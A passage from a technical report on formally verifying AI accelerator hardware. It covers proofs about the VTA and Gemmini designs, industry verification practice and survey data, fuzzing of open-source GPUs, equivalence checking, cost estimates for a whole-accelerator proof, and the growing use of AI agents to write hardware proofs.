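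Wu, Xie and Yang did prove a theorem about every instruction of an accelerator, but for a model of the design, not its RTL. Wu, Xie and Yang, in *Certifying Sequential Consistency of Machine Learning Accelerators*, study the Versatile Tensor Accelerator (VTA), an open design with separate modules that load data, compute and store results. The modules work at the same time, so VTA can load the next piece of data while it computes with the last one. Flags in the instructions tell each module when to wait for another. The theorem is:

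for every valid program *p* and starting state *s*, Concurrent(*s*, *p*) = Sequential(*s*, *p*)

Here each side is the final state after running the program, with the modules running at overlapping times on the left and the instructions running one at a time on the right. The proof is by induction on the length of the program, so it holds for programs of any length. It takes 14,274 lines of Dafny, a verification language, which is about eight times as many as the definitions take, and the computer checks it in 35 minutes.

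The theorem covers only valid programs, which never deadlock, never overwrite data before another module has read it, and never have different modules load from and store to the same location in main memory. The compiler must guarantee this by setting the flags correctly. The theorem would also hold for an accelerator that multiplied wrongly, since both sides would contain the same wrong product. Wu and colleagues argue that NVDLA has the same structure and that the proof therefore applies to it too, but they mechanised the proof only for VTA.

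### A specification extracted from the RTL

*TensorLift* works in the opposite direction, deriving a specification from a finished design. For each instruction and each piece of software-visible state, a tool traces the RTL through the necessary clock cycles and writes out how the new value depends on the old ones. The result is correct but almost unreadable, because a single multiplication appears as hundreds of operations on bits. Automatic passes then replace familiar patterns, such as a multiplication whose result feeds an addition, with shorter descriptions. One processing element of the open-source accelerator Gemmini shrinks from 686 lines to 49, of which 17 describe the calculation. Control logic has fewer of these patterns, and Gemmini's execution controller shrinks by only 24 percent.

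The researchers obtained descriptions of all 11 instructions that Gemmini's controllers decode and all four VTA instructions. They used the solver z3 to prove that the short descriptions of the main calculations and data transfers, including 13 parts of VTA's data path, match the long ones, but they only tested the rest.

Gemmini's processing elements form a square grid, normally 16 by 16, and the proof for one of them takes about 25 milliseconds. It covers grids of any size because every element is the same circuit and the proof allows any input values, so it doesn't matter which neighbour supplies them. In a column of *n* elements that pass a running total from one to the next, the proof about a single element gives:

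sᵢ = sᵢ₋₁ + aᵢbᵢ

If s₀ is the initial total *c*, applying this *n* times gives:

sₙ = c + a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

This is the dot product that the column should compute, whether *n* is 16 or 1,000. The second step also requires each aᵢ to reach its element in the same cycle as the running total, which depends on the wiring and the controllers. A grid of 256 correct elements would still produce wrong matrices if two of its wires were crossed. The argument works for Gemmini because each element simply passes its results on. It would not work for the switches in an on-chip network, which can block each other. A larger grid doesn't slow the proof, but it does slow the extraction of the descriptions, because the tool has to follow the RTL through more cycles.

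None of this shows that Gemmini is correct, because both descriptions come from the same RTL. Suppose Gemmini should limit a result to 127 but the RTL limits it to 126. The tool would extract a limit of 126, and z3 would confirm it. A specification can expose a design error only if it comes from a source other than the RTL, such as a standard, a mathematical formula or a person who knows what the chip is for.

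An extracted specification is still useful, because people can read 17 lines and compare them with what they intended. For Gemmini, this comparison exposed errors in a hand-written specification, which gave three loading instructions one shared setting for the spacing of data in memory, whereas the hardware has a separate setting for each. For VTA, the extracted behaviour agreed with the project's documentation, which the tool had not used. This agreement is evidence that VTA does what its designers intended, but it is not a proof, because people checked it by reading. The extracted Gemmini specification was also accurate enough to generate a compiler whose programs run about as fast as hand-written ones.

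### Who can check a proof about a secret design?

Gemmini, VTA and NVDLA appear so often in this research because anyone can download their RTL. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examined the NVDLA module that receives configuration requests. In simulation, the module accepted all 31 requests it was sent and passed 30 of them to internal units without checking whether the sender had permission. The other request used an address that belongs to no unit. Whether this is a security hole depends on the chip around NVDLA, which may filter requests first. The study tests one module and proves nothing about the rest of NVDLA. Outsiders can't run even this kind of test on the RTL of NVIDIA's Rubin or AMD's MI455X, because it is secret.

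A theorem about a chip refers to its design, so nobody can check the proof without the RTL. Outsiders can only test the finished chip. A vendor could narrow this gap in steps, disclosing more at each one.

| What the vendor discloses | What others can then check | What they still have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| An exact specification of each instruction, including rounding | Whether tests on real chips contradict it, and whether software is correct on a chip that obeys it | That the vendor has proved anything |
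| The properties, constraints and proof depths as well | Whether the properties are strong enough and the constraints reasonable | That the RTL passed |
| The RTL, to an independent auditor | The auditor can rerun every proof | The auditor, and that the factory received the same design |
| The RTL, to everyone | Anyone can rerun every proof | That the factory received the same design |

The first step would reveal little about tensor cores, because competitors can recover the rounding rules by repeating published academic experiments. A vendor could issue a new specification with each generation, so publishing a rule would not commit it to using that rule in future chips. Properties and constraints reveal more, since they describe queues, priorities and other internal design choices that companies regard as trade secrets.

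An auditor would have to rerun the tools and look for constraints that hide bugs, rather than rely on a report that the design was proven. Proof assistants make this easier than model checkers do, because they produce a proof that a small program can recheck. The vendor could also publish a cryptographic hash of the RTL, a short fingerprint that changes if the files do, so that everyone knows which version the auditor saw. To show that the chip on sale came from those files, the auditor would also need equivalence checks down to the final netlist, including any late repairs by hand, and some assurance about the factory.

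Cryptography might eventually remove the need for an auditor. A vendor could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof to convince anyone that a proof checker had accepted a proof about the RTL matching a published hash, without revealing the RTL. The specification would still have to be public, because otherwise customers wouldn't know what had been proved about the design.

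## How much do design houses verify formally, and which faults still escape?

Public knowledge of formal verification at chip companies comes from what their engineers publish. These accounts describe routine proofs of arithmetic units, model checking of selected control blocks, and equivalence checks on whole netlists. Companies still rely on testing to check the behaviour of the complete chip, and an industry survey suggests that very few chips are ready for sale in their first manufactured version.

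### NVIDIA's practice since 2002

NVIDIA was an early backer of formal tools. In 1999 Singhal co-founded Jasper, whose model checker the CHERIoT-Ibex team later used. Jasper struggled to raise money, but a trial at NVIDIA went well enough that NVIDIA invested in 2002 in return for six future licences. Singhal says the investment saved the company. For years Jasper supplied an engineer along with the software, so its customers were paying mainly to have bugs found.

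Abu-Haimed (2007), in *Formal Deployment at NVIDIA*, lists what the company did with formal tools five years later:

| Task | Where NVIDIA used it in 2007 |
|---|---|
| Compare two netlists | The full chip |
| Compare RTL with a netlist | Some units, of 10 to 20 million gates |
| Compare RTL with an architectural model | Mainly floating-point arithmetic |
| Generate tests automatically | Designs of 10 million gates |
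| Check properties | Control logic and data transport with fewer than 5,000 flip-flops |
| Prove a block completely | A few critical blocks, with intensive manual effort |

Equivalence checks could handle designs thousands of times larger than property checks, because they can usually treat each clock cycle separately. The designers wrote the properties themselves. Abu-Haimed lists "ignorance of managers and designers" as an obstacle, along with the difficulty of the proofs.

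In 2021 NVIDIA bought Oski, a verification company that Singhal had also founded and that had worked with NVIDIA for more than ten years. NVIDIA said it bought Oski because getting the first silicon right had never been more important and because even powerful formal tools need great expertise. It promised to dramatically increase its investment in formal verification.

Two years later, Yeung and colleagues described five levels at which engineers use it:

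| Level | Typical checks | Source of the properties |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Automatic checks | Unreachable code, unknown values that spread from uninitialised storage | The tool |
| 2. Ready-made applications | Wiring between blocks, access to registers, clock gating | The tool, from a description of the intended connections or settings |
| 3. Assertions | Arbiters, queues, handshakes, bus protocols | Engineers who know the RTL |
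| 4. Block sign-off | Warp sequencers, load/store units, cache controllers | Formal specialists, from the block's specification |
| 5. System architecture | Deadlock, cache coherence, system-level security | Architects and formal specialists |

Only from level 4 upwards do engineers try to show that a block does its whole job.

Formal tools can check a very large design if the question is narrow. In the same presentation, engineers from the chip maker NXP describe checking a chip of about 50 million gates, in which 8 units can send requests to 14 others. They asked the tool where two security-critical signals could end up. After three hours, it had found a destination that should never have received them. The tool could ignore most of the chip's behaviour because the question was only about where information could flow.

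The blocks that go through formal sign-off have also grown. The largest node in NVIDIA's on-chip network had 75,000 registers even after engineers replaced its switches with models. If each register is a single flip-flop, that is about 15 times the limit for property checking in 2007.

NVIDIA tests the behaviour of complete chips on prototypes built from FPGAs. In April, Siemens (2026) announced that it and NVIDIA had captured trillions of cycles of a design within days, enough to run real AI workloads before manufacture. But a chip running at 2.4 gigahertz, the top speed of AMD's MI455X, completes a trillion cycles in about seven minutes, so a bug that appears once a week on a single chip could easily escape.

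### What other companies have published

Most of the other evidence comes from reports on individual blocks.

| Part of the accelerator | Kind of result | Companies | Gaps in the published accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic units | Complete C-to-RTL proofs | AMD, Intel, Google, Qualcomm, Amazon | The exact rounding rules of most tensor cores |
| Resource manager | Bounded proof | AMD | The rest of the scheduling logic |
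| Caches | Some full proofs, some bounded | NVIDIA, Qualcomm | Qualcomm's share of complete proofs |
| On-chip network | Checks on nodes and switches, some of them possibly bounded | NVIDIA | Results for the mesh, final sign-off figures |
| Designs with disabled units | Complete equivalence proofs for 75 percent of blocks | Qualcomm | Proofs for the blocks that distribute and collect traffic |
| Error correction | Complete proofs for one- and two-bit errors | Qualcomm | Other companies' practice |
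| HBM controller | Mostly simulation | Synopsys, Rambus | Controllers that accelerator makers design themselves |
| Deep-learning block in a larger chip | Full proofs of control, bounded proofs of arithmetic | Intel | A theorem about the output of a neural network layer |

Arm's most detailed accounts are about its CPUs. Google makes TPUs, but its engineers' part of the joint presentation covers cryptographic circuits and an FP32 multiplier. The Amazon and Microsoft papers cover the arithmetic in those companies' accelerators, but not the control logic around it.

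A gap in the table may mean that a company has proved nothing, or that it has proved a lot but treats the details as trade secrets. Secrecy is a likely explanation for the gaps in HBM controllers, schedulers and cache coherence. NVIDIA's five levels include coherence, but the examples in its slides are a crossbar, a request coalescer and a cache controller, so the slides don't show whether NVIDIA has proved coherence for any of its GPUs.

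### Why case reports favour successes

Engineers choose to formally verify the blocks that look feasible. In NVIDIA's method, the first planning step is to identify suitable blocks and estimate the effort. The results are therefore little evidence of how the method would work on the blocks left to simulation.

Companies also choose which projects to present, and tool vendors have an interest in the choice. A Synopsys manager opened the joint presentation with figures on how much faster the company's formal tool had become. Google, NXP and Qualcomm then gave talks that all featured Synopsys tools.

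The number of bugs that formal verification finds depends heavily on when the team starts. NVIDIA's slides compare three projects. In one, the formal team began before the designers had written any RTL and found both simple and complex bugs. In the other two, the team worked on reused or updated blocks and found mainly complex bugs. An early start is useful, but it raises the total with many bugs that simulation would have found a few weeks later. Claims that simulation would have missed a bug are usually engineers' estimates, because nobody repeats the project with simulation alone.

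Some reports include failures. Google's engineers wanted to prove that a countermeasure in an encryption circuit never changes the circuit's results. The proofs for encryption took an hour or less, but those for decryption had not finished after several days. Synopsys then built a customised solver, which completed the proof for 256-bit keys in 12 hours. A smaller customer might not have received that help.

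### What the industry survey shows

The broadest figures come from a regular survey by the Wilson Research Group and Siemens EDA, which sells verification tools. SemiWiki reports that teams use formal verification on about 30 to 35 percent of designs, and that about half of that use consists of ready-made applications such as those at NVIDIA's level 2. The 30 to 35 percent figure doesn't show how much of each design the formal tools cover. The article also reports a complaint from the head of Axiomise, which sells formal verification services, that companies get far less out of formal methods than they could.

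The survey also covers first-silicon success, meaning that a chip can go into production without a corrected version, or respin. According to Siemens, the success rate was around 30 percent for two decades and 24 percent in 2022. It fell to 14.4 percent in 2024 and to 5 percent in Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026).

The fall from 24 to 14.4 percent may partly reflect different people answering, because the survey's recruitment changed in 2024. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) says that the researchers found participants through industry lists until 2022 and have used a company that supplies qualified respondents since 2024. However, Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) says that the 2024 sample also came from industry lists.

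The 2024 and 2026 surveys are easier to compare. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) had 604 participants, 320 of whom worked on custom chips and the rest on FPGAs. If all 320 answered the question, 5 percent is 16 people. Chance would move that figure by only about 2.4 percentage points either way, so it can't easily explain the drop. A change in the mix of projects might explain part of it, because more participants than before were working on CPUs, GPUs and AI accelerators. If such chips need more respins than simpler ones, the average success rate would fall even if no type of project had become less successful.

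Siemens EDA does not claim to know why first-silicon success declined in 2024. Schedules probably contributed. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* quotes Harry Foster, who leads the survey, as saying that 75 percent of projects were late that year, compared with a historical two-thirds. In Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, Foster writes that the decline was especially sharp among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, including large cloud providers. Several AI accelerators come from such companies.

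Logic and functional errors, the kind that proofs about RTL can prevent, were the leading cause of respins in 2022 and remain a major one. But participants in the 2026 study also reported problems with firmware, security, power, clocking and timing. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) points out that a product can fail even when all of its chip's formal properties hold, because hardware, firmware and workloads interact in ways that nobody specified.

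### Bugs in open-source GPUs

In their case reports, companies count the bugs that engineers found before manufacture, not those that reached customers. Open-source GPUs give a better view of what designers miss, because anyone can test the RTL.

*Fuzzing Open-Source GPU Hardware with SIMT Program Generation*, by Gao, Wang and colleagues, presents FuzzGPU, a tool that tests GPU designs with large numbers of generated programs. The programs are valid but include awkward cases, such as branches that send the threads of a warp in different directions and barriers that make warps wait for each other without deadlocking. FuzzGPU runs each program on the simulated RTL and on an instruction-set simulator, then compares the results. Moussa and colleagues report that it found 20 previously unknown bugs in the open GPUs Vortex and Ventus, and that the work led to 10 entries in the public catalogue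 of security vulnerabilities.

At least one of the 20 bugs FuzzGPU reported was in Vortex's instruction-set simulator, not its RTL. FuzzGPU demonstrates each RTL bug with a program on which the hardware and the specification disagree. A complete proof that the RTL implements the instruction set can't succeed while such a program exists, so attempting one would have exposed all the RTL bugs, provided that the specification was right and the theorem also ruled out hangs. Proofs of isolated properties, such as that a queue never overflows, might have missed all of them.

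Moussa and colleagues describe other faults in Vortex in enough detail to judge which kind of proof would have caught them.

| Fault | Would a proof have caught it? |
|---|---|
| Some jumps keep the lowest bit of the target address, which RISC-V requires the processor to clear | Yes, against the RISC-V standard, but not against Vortex's own simulator |
| A square root is wrong in the last binary digit | Yes, with C-to-RTL equivalence checking |
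| Some modules receive an unknown reset value for one cycle | Yes, with an automatic check for unknown values, or if the analysis includes the reset itself |
| The GPU can't recover when memory returns an error | Only if the constraints allow memory to return errors |
| The time limit for detecting stalls never scales with the configuration | Only if someone wrote a property about the limit |

FuzzGPU found that Vortex's simulator had the same jump bug as the RTL. Vortex's developers maintain the two together and had deliberately copied the jump behaviour into the simulator, so a proof that the simulator and RTL agree would have succeeded anyway. About half of the jumps in one set of standard random tests triggered the bug.

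Exhaustive simulation could have found the square-root bug without a proof. The operation has one 32-bit input, so a simulation running a million cases per second could try every input in 72 minutes for each rounding mode. An earlier check, which compared results only at the end of each program, had missed the bug because it allowed errors of that size.

The reset bug, by contrast, made assertions in the RTL fail at the start of the project, but the team changed them to ignore unknown values so that the simulations could run. Months later the team restored the original assertions and found that the failures had come from a real bug. Formal tools would not have prevented this, since an engineer under pressure can suppress a failing property in a model checker just as easily.

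More random testing seems unlikely to find many of the remaining bugs. Moussa and colleagues ran 90 additional random programs on Vortex and exercised almost nothing new. Programs written for particular hardware features reached situations that the random ones had missed. They recommend formal verification for the logic that handles cache misses and for the arbiter that completes instructions. They would start with the stack that records which threads of a warp took which side of a branch. Three of its properties are easy to state: pushes and pops balance, nothing is popped from an empty stack, and the right threads become active again when the branches rejoin.

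### From RTL to gates

Once engineers have verified the RTL, they need to show that synthesis preserved its behaviour. The full-chip equivalence checks of 2007 were possible because this problem divides into small pieces. Let *x* stand for the inputs of a design in one clock cycle and *y* for the values in its flip-flops. The logic in front of flip-flop *j* computes its next value, *g*ⱼ(*x*, *y*). If synthesis has kept the same flip-flops, the tool pairs each one in the RTL with its counterpart in the netlist and proves, for every *j*:

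*g*ⱼ(*x*, *y*) in the RTL = *g*ⱼ(*x*, *y*) in the netlist, for all *x* and *y*

It does the same for the outputs. If both designs start with the same values, they have the same values after one tick, and therefore after every later tick. The circuit with three flip-flops needs three such comparisons, and a core with four million flip-flops needs four million. But each comparison involves only the logic that feeds one flip-flop, and many computers can share the work.

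The check can raise false alarms because it covers all values of *y*, including states that the design never reaches. The three-flip-flop circuit never enters stage 11, so a synthesis tool may simplify the gates without preserving their behavior in that stage. The RTL and the netlist would then differ in stage 11, and an engineer would have to tell the checker that this stage can't occur. The pairing also fails if the synthesis tool moves logic from one side of a flip-flop to the other. Engineers then have to give the tool hints or use sequential equivalence checking, which is much harder.

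Later tools and manual repairs change the netlist again, so NVIDIA also compared netlists with each other. If every step is checked this way, whatever engineers have proved about the RTL also holds for the final netlist.

The result still depends on the checking tools. A checker that misinterprets a Verilog construct in the same way as the synthesis tool will accept a wrong netlist. Abu-Haimed lists two competing products, Formality and LEC, for these comparisons. Running both on the same design would reduce the risk, because two independently written programs are less likely to share a mistake. A solver can also record the steps of its proof so that a small, separate program can check them.

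An equivalence checker is more practical for an accelerator than verified synthesis, because it doesn't depend on how the synthesis tool produced the netlist. Verified synthesis, as in Lööw's Lutsig, would remove the need for a separate check, but a commercial synthesis tool has many more optimisations than Lutsig, and its maker would have to update the proof whenever one changed.

### Faults outside the logic

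A proof about a netlist assumes that every flip-flop stores the right value at each clock tick. At 2.4 gigahertz, signals have about 417 picoseconds to pass through the gates between two flip-flops. If one path takes 430 picoseconds, a flip-flop may store an old value, and the theorem no longer describes the chip. Engineers check these delays with static timing analysis across a range of temperatures, voltages and manufacturing variations. They need other checks where a signal passes between parts with different clocks, because a flip-flop that samples a changing signal can hover between 0 and 1 for a while. Analogue circuits, such as those in the HBM interface, need their own simulations and measurements.

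Manufacturing defects affect individual chips, so the factory has to test each one. Designers add circuits that let a tester load values into the flip-flops and read out the results. A proof can show that these circuits work as designed, but not that a particular chip has no broken wire.

Formal tools can, however, analyse what a given physical fault would do. NXP's engineers did this for a car chip's memory controller, which had about 330,000 possible faults. Some of these faults held a signal permanently at one value, and others changed it briefly.

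| Result for each fault | Simulation only | Structural formal analysis, then simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2% | 50% |
| Dangerous, and the chip's safety mechanisms detect it | 4% | 4% |
| Dangerous, and they don't | 6% | 6% |
| Not yet settled | 88% | 40% |

The formal tool looked for faults that have no path to any output that matters. Simulation had not established whether most of these were harmless, because a fault that did no harm in one test might do harm in another. This kind of analysis doesn't predict how often faults occur, which depends on the manufacturing process, radiation and wear.

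Finally, a chip can reveal secrets while computing every result correctly. An attacker may be able to work out an encryption key from small variations in a circuit's power consumption or timing. Google's encryption circuit has a countermeasure that disguises its internal data to prevent this. Google's engineers proved that the circuit gives the same output with the countermeasure on or off, but they did not prove that the countermeasure hides the key.

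Engineers can state some of these requirements as properties. To rule out one kind of timing leak, they could give two copies of a circuit different keys and prove that both always finish in the same cycle. They can't do the same for power consumption using RTL alone, because RTL doesn't describe how much current a circuit draws.

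## What would a proof of a whole accelerator cost, and is AI lowering the price?

Published figures for smaller projects suggest that proving a whole accelerator correct would take between 40 and 4,000 person-years without AI. AI systems now write most of the proofs in some projects, which reduces one of the largest parts of the work. Someone still has to decide what the chip should do, and the effort that takes has fallen much less.

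### Where the effort goes

A proof of a whole accelerator first requires a specification. According to both Singhal and NVIDIA's slides in the presentation by Yeung and colleagues, a reference model can take as much work as the RTL. Planning the proofs also requires experts with years of experience, according to the slides. Accelerator teams have little published work to build on. When Gaonkar and colleagues looked for open formal descriptions of AI accelerator hardware, they knew of only one compiler framework that supplied any.

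The second cost is finding invariants, which the CHERIoT-Ibex team did almost entirely by hand even for a small processor.

Next, engineers have to join the block proofs into one theorem. Proof assistants make this fairly easy if everyone states their results in the right form. Lee and Kang rely on a rule that can be written as:

if A ⊑ S, then C[A] ⊑ C[S]

Here A ⊑ S means that the specification S allows everything block A does, and C[ ] is the rest of the design with a gap for the block. Once engineers have proved A ⊑ S, they can replace A with the much simpler S when verifying the rest of the design. Lee and Kang plan to add caches this way, without changing the existing proofs. Results from model checkers are harder to combine. If a tool has shown only that a queue with three entries behaves correctly for 24 cycles, the proof of a neighbouring block can't assume that the full-size queue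 always does.

Finally, engineers have to repeat some of this work whenever the design changes. They fix bugs and adjust the RTL until shortly before manufacture, and then start on the next generation. Even the specification may need rewriting. NVIDIA, for example, changed the arithmetic of its tensor cores between the V100 and the A100, and again for the H100.

### An estimate

A simple estimate multiplies three numbers:

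total effort = number of distinct blocks × effort per block × allowance for joining the proofs

The low case assumes about 40 blocks because Qualcomm divided a mobile GPU into that many to compare versions of it. A large accelerator also has HBM controllers and links to other chips, so the high case assumes 100.

The low figure for effort per block comes from NVIDIA's request coalescer, which took about 0.65 person-years to verify, including the expert's time. The high figure is the 20 person-years Intel spent verifying the execution cluster of the first Core i7. The allowances for joining the block proofs are guesses.

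| Assumption | Low | High | Total if only this assumption is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct blocks | 40 | 100 | 98 person-years |
| Effort per block | 0.65 person-years | 20 person-years | 1,200 person-years |
| Allowance for joining | 1.5 | 2 | 52 person-years |
| Total | 39 person-years | 4,000 person-years | – |

The estimate depends far more on the effort per block than on the other two assumptions. The low figure comes from the coalescer, whose proofs did not cover the full-size block, so a complete proof would take more effort. Intel's cluster, the source of the high figure, carries out all of a processor's internal micro-instructions, so an average block would take less. A few hundred person-years seems more likely than either extreme.

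A software proof provides a rough check on the high case. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C, or about 435 lines per person-year. AMD's resource manager has about 13,000 lines. At seL4's rate, 100 blocks of that length would take about 3,000 person-years, compared with 2,000 in the high case before the allowance for joining. Lines of C and RTL are not equally hard to verify, so the two estimates may be close partly by luck.

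If an engineer costs 300,000 dollars a year, the proof would cost about 12 million to 1.2 billion dollars. In the high case, finishing within two years would also take 2,000 specialists. If the next generation changed half of the blocks, redoing their proofs would take another 20 to 2,000 person-years.

### AI as a proof writer

The seL4 proof has about 23 lines for every line of code, and the proof for the simplest of the verified DRAM controllers has almost the same ratio. At that rate, an accelerator with 1.3 million lines of RTL would need about 30 million lines of proof. A few years ago, writing that much proof would have been hopeless. But in September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reported that the company's model Claude, working largely autonomously, had written 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Those lines form a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem,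 with 29,500 intermediate theorems.

The length of a proof is therefore no longer the obstacle. However, Fermat's Last Theorem fits in one sentence and mathematicians agree on what it means, whereas a theorem about an accelerator would need a specification that may run to hundreds of thousands of lines.

The best evidence from software is Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026) that the proofs total 180 million lines.

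These proofs cover 239 test programs that call the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Each theorem says that a program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on inputs under 64 megabytes. Nobody had to specify what each library should compute, because the requirement is the same for all of them. The hardware equivalent would be a proof that no queue in a GPU ever overflows, which would be useful but would not show that the GPU's results are correct. The theorems assume a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, so they depend on the hardware behaving like that model.

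Lee and Kang designed the initial specifications, invariants and circuits for their multiprocessor, and AI agents then wrote most of the proof. The agents could freely change invariants and intermediate lemmas, because these don't affect the statement of the final theorem. They needed permission to change a specification or the agreed hardware design.

The researchers and the agents corrected each other's specifications. An agent noticed that one of the researchers' intermediate specifications allowed behaviour that the next one forbade, and proposed the right fix. But when the agents added atomic instructions, which read and write memory in one step, they made the RISC-V specification too strict. It required an atomic write to come after the core's earlier writes, but the hardware can make it visible sooner, so the researchers had to suggest a better rule. The researchers also reviewed about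 500 lines of definitions by hand after one such task.

### Small circuits, any width

Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitProver*, tested AI agents on 63 small circuits written in Chisel, a hardware language. Many of the circuits have an adjustable width, and the agents had to prove them correct in Lean for every width at once. The success rate depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Circuits proved, out of 63 |
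|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63 |

One of the circuits is a carry-skip adder, which divides two long numbers into blocks of *b* bits. If the numbers differ in every bit of a block, the two pieces add up to 2ᵇ − 1. For example, 1010 + 0101 = 1111, which is 15. Adding an incoming carry of 1 gives 2ᵇ, so the block produces a carry exactly when it receives one. The circuit can therefore send the carry straight past the block. The agent proved this for one block, then proved a second lemma extending it to any number of blocks.

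CircuitProver stores lemmas like the second one so that agents can reuse them for other adders. With the stored lemmas and advice, the agents proved four multipliers and dividers from open-source processors in less than half the time they needed without them. This should help with new chip generations, which reuse much of the previous design.

The circuits average 43 lines, and the longest has 377, so success on all 63 is little evidence that the method would work on a GPU scheduler. Errors could also enter before the proof begins, when an agent writes the formal specification from an English description and a program translates the circuit into Lean. Yang and colleagues checked both steps by exhaustive simulation, but only at small widths, so an error that appears only at larger widths could remain.

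Most commercial RTL is written in Verilog or SystemVerilog, not Chisel. *Rtl2lean* (2026) presents a tool that translates existing RTL into Lean and uses AI to write lemmas about it, but describes such proofs as still laborious. *CktFormalizer* (2026) avoids the translation by having AI agents write new circuits in a language embedded in Lean.

### RTL written together with its proof

In *FormalRTL* (2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues let AI agents write the RTL as well. A compiler tool splits a C reference model into functions, and an agent writes a hardware module for each one. An equivalence checker then compares each module with its function. If they differ, another agent uses the counterexample to repair the module. The system begins with the simplest functions, so later modules build on ones that have already passed.

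Li and colleagues ran the system 20 times on each module and allowed up to 20 repairs. HiFloat8 is an 8-bit number format for Huawei's AI chips.

| Module | Lines of RTL, including its parts | Correct at first attempt | Correct after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-zero counter | 49 | 90% | 100% |
| FP16 multiplier | 566 | 15% | 95% |
| FP16 subtraction of magnitudes | 700 | 5% | 95% |
| HiFloat8 adder, pipelined | 982 | 20% | 70% |
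| FP16 adder, top level | 1,130 | 65% | 100% |

The last row assumes that the adder's parts are already correct. The agents succeed on two of those parts in 85 and 95 percent of runs, so a complete run can succeed at most about 81 percent of the time. When the agents had to write and debug the whole adder in one piece, they never succeeded. A failed run does little harm because the checker catches the failure and the agents can try again.

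The circuits are correct but slow. The HiFloat8 multiplier has an 85 percent longer delay than an engineer's version and takes up 37 percent more area. Li and colleagues also left complex control logic for later, and that is where conventional proofs most often remain incomplete. They used GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, so newer models would probably do better.

AI-designed hardware doesn't always come with a proof. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an AI agent that designed a multiply-accumulate circuit and checked it by simulation. The original RTL and the final netlist both gave exactly the right results, but the test always loaded the weights over eight cycles, so the circuit might fail if a controller loaded them differently.

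### When the design changes

The most relevant test for accelerators involves a 32-way dot product from a TPU-like design. In *Spec-Driven Hardware Evolution via Executable Contract Refinement and Proof-Guided RTL Update*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to add the TF32 number format to a unit that already handled INT8, FP4 and FP8. To learn which part of the RTL implements which part of the C model, the agents first introduced faults, such as a shift in the wrong direction, and checked which outputs the equivalence checker flagged. Then they changed the RTL and repaired it until the checker accepted it.

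With GPT-5.4, the task took 91 minutes and cost $15.65. Without the deliberate faults, the agents needed ten rounds of repair instead of two. Only three of the models tested completed the task.

Before the agents could start, people had to prepare and approve the new C model and the rules for comparing it with the RTL, which took about one person-day. At $300,000 a year, a working day costs about $1,200, so this specification work accounted for almost 99 percent of the cost. The example covers one arithmetic unit, whose correct output is easy to define. Specifying a cache or scheduler would probably take people much longer.

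AI can also help catch changes that break a block's existing behaviour, whether engineers or agents make them. Homs, Palomar and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI mess my RTL?*, had language models write properties about finished modules, keep those that a model checker could prove, and check them again after each change. This cost an average of half a euro per module. When an AI agent reorganised an arbiter, one property failed, which revealed that the agent had confused two states.

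The method assumes that the original RTL is correct, so the properties treat any bugs in it as correct behavior. The best sets of properties covered all of an arithmetic unit but only 39 percent of a unit that translates memory addresses, even though no module was longer than about 420 lines.

### How far would the estimate fall?

Amazon's project on FP16 arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much time AI could save. Getting the proofs to finish took half of the project's eight weeks, so it would still have taken four weeks if AI had reduced that time to zero. If the same share applied to a whole accelerator, the low estimate would fall from 39 to about 20 person-years.

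The high estimate could fall much further, because a complete proof probably involves more proof writing for each line of specification. If proof writing were 90 percent of the work, which is a guess, and AI did all of it, 4,000 person-years would become 400, plus the cost of running the AI. AI can also draft specifications, as it did for TF32, but someone has to decide whether the draft describes the chip they want.

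Making proofs easier doesn't give outsiders access to proprietary RTL either. NVIDIA and AMD could use these methods on their own designs now, but independent researchers have to work with open designs.

### Will cheap proofs make verified hardware practical?

Tegmark and Omohundro, who proposed GPUs that run only code with a valid proof, expect AI to make such systems practical. Their strongest reason is that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A powerful AI can search for the proof, and people need to trust only a small checking program. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, makes the same argument for software. It doesn't matter if a language model writes an invalid proof, because the checker rejects it and the model must try again. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that formal verification can scale if AI can automate proofs. Galois works in formal methods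 and has an interest in that conclusion, but the 2026 results support its point about automating proofs.

Andrew Dickson, a critic of plans to base AI safety on formal verification, objects that proofs are about symbols, while the guarantees people want are about the physical world. This objection is weaker for RTL than for, say, a robot's effect on its surroundings, because RTL is itself a precise set of symbols. But it still applies to the manufactured chip, which no proof about the RTL or netlist covers.

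A more serious difficulty for chip designs is that a checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that the bottleneck has moved from building proofs to choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, makes the simpler point that "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify". Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the field, but he has little confidence in a system just because it is called formally verified, since people use the phrase to mean such different things.

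Trying to prove something often exposes a bad specification, as happened when an agent corrected Lee and Kang's. This works only when the specification conflicts with something else, such as the design or another specification. If a company misunderstands what its customers need and builds exactly what it specified, a proof won't reveal the mistake.

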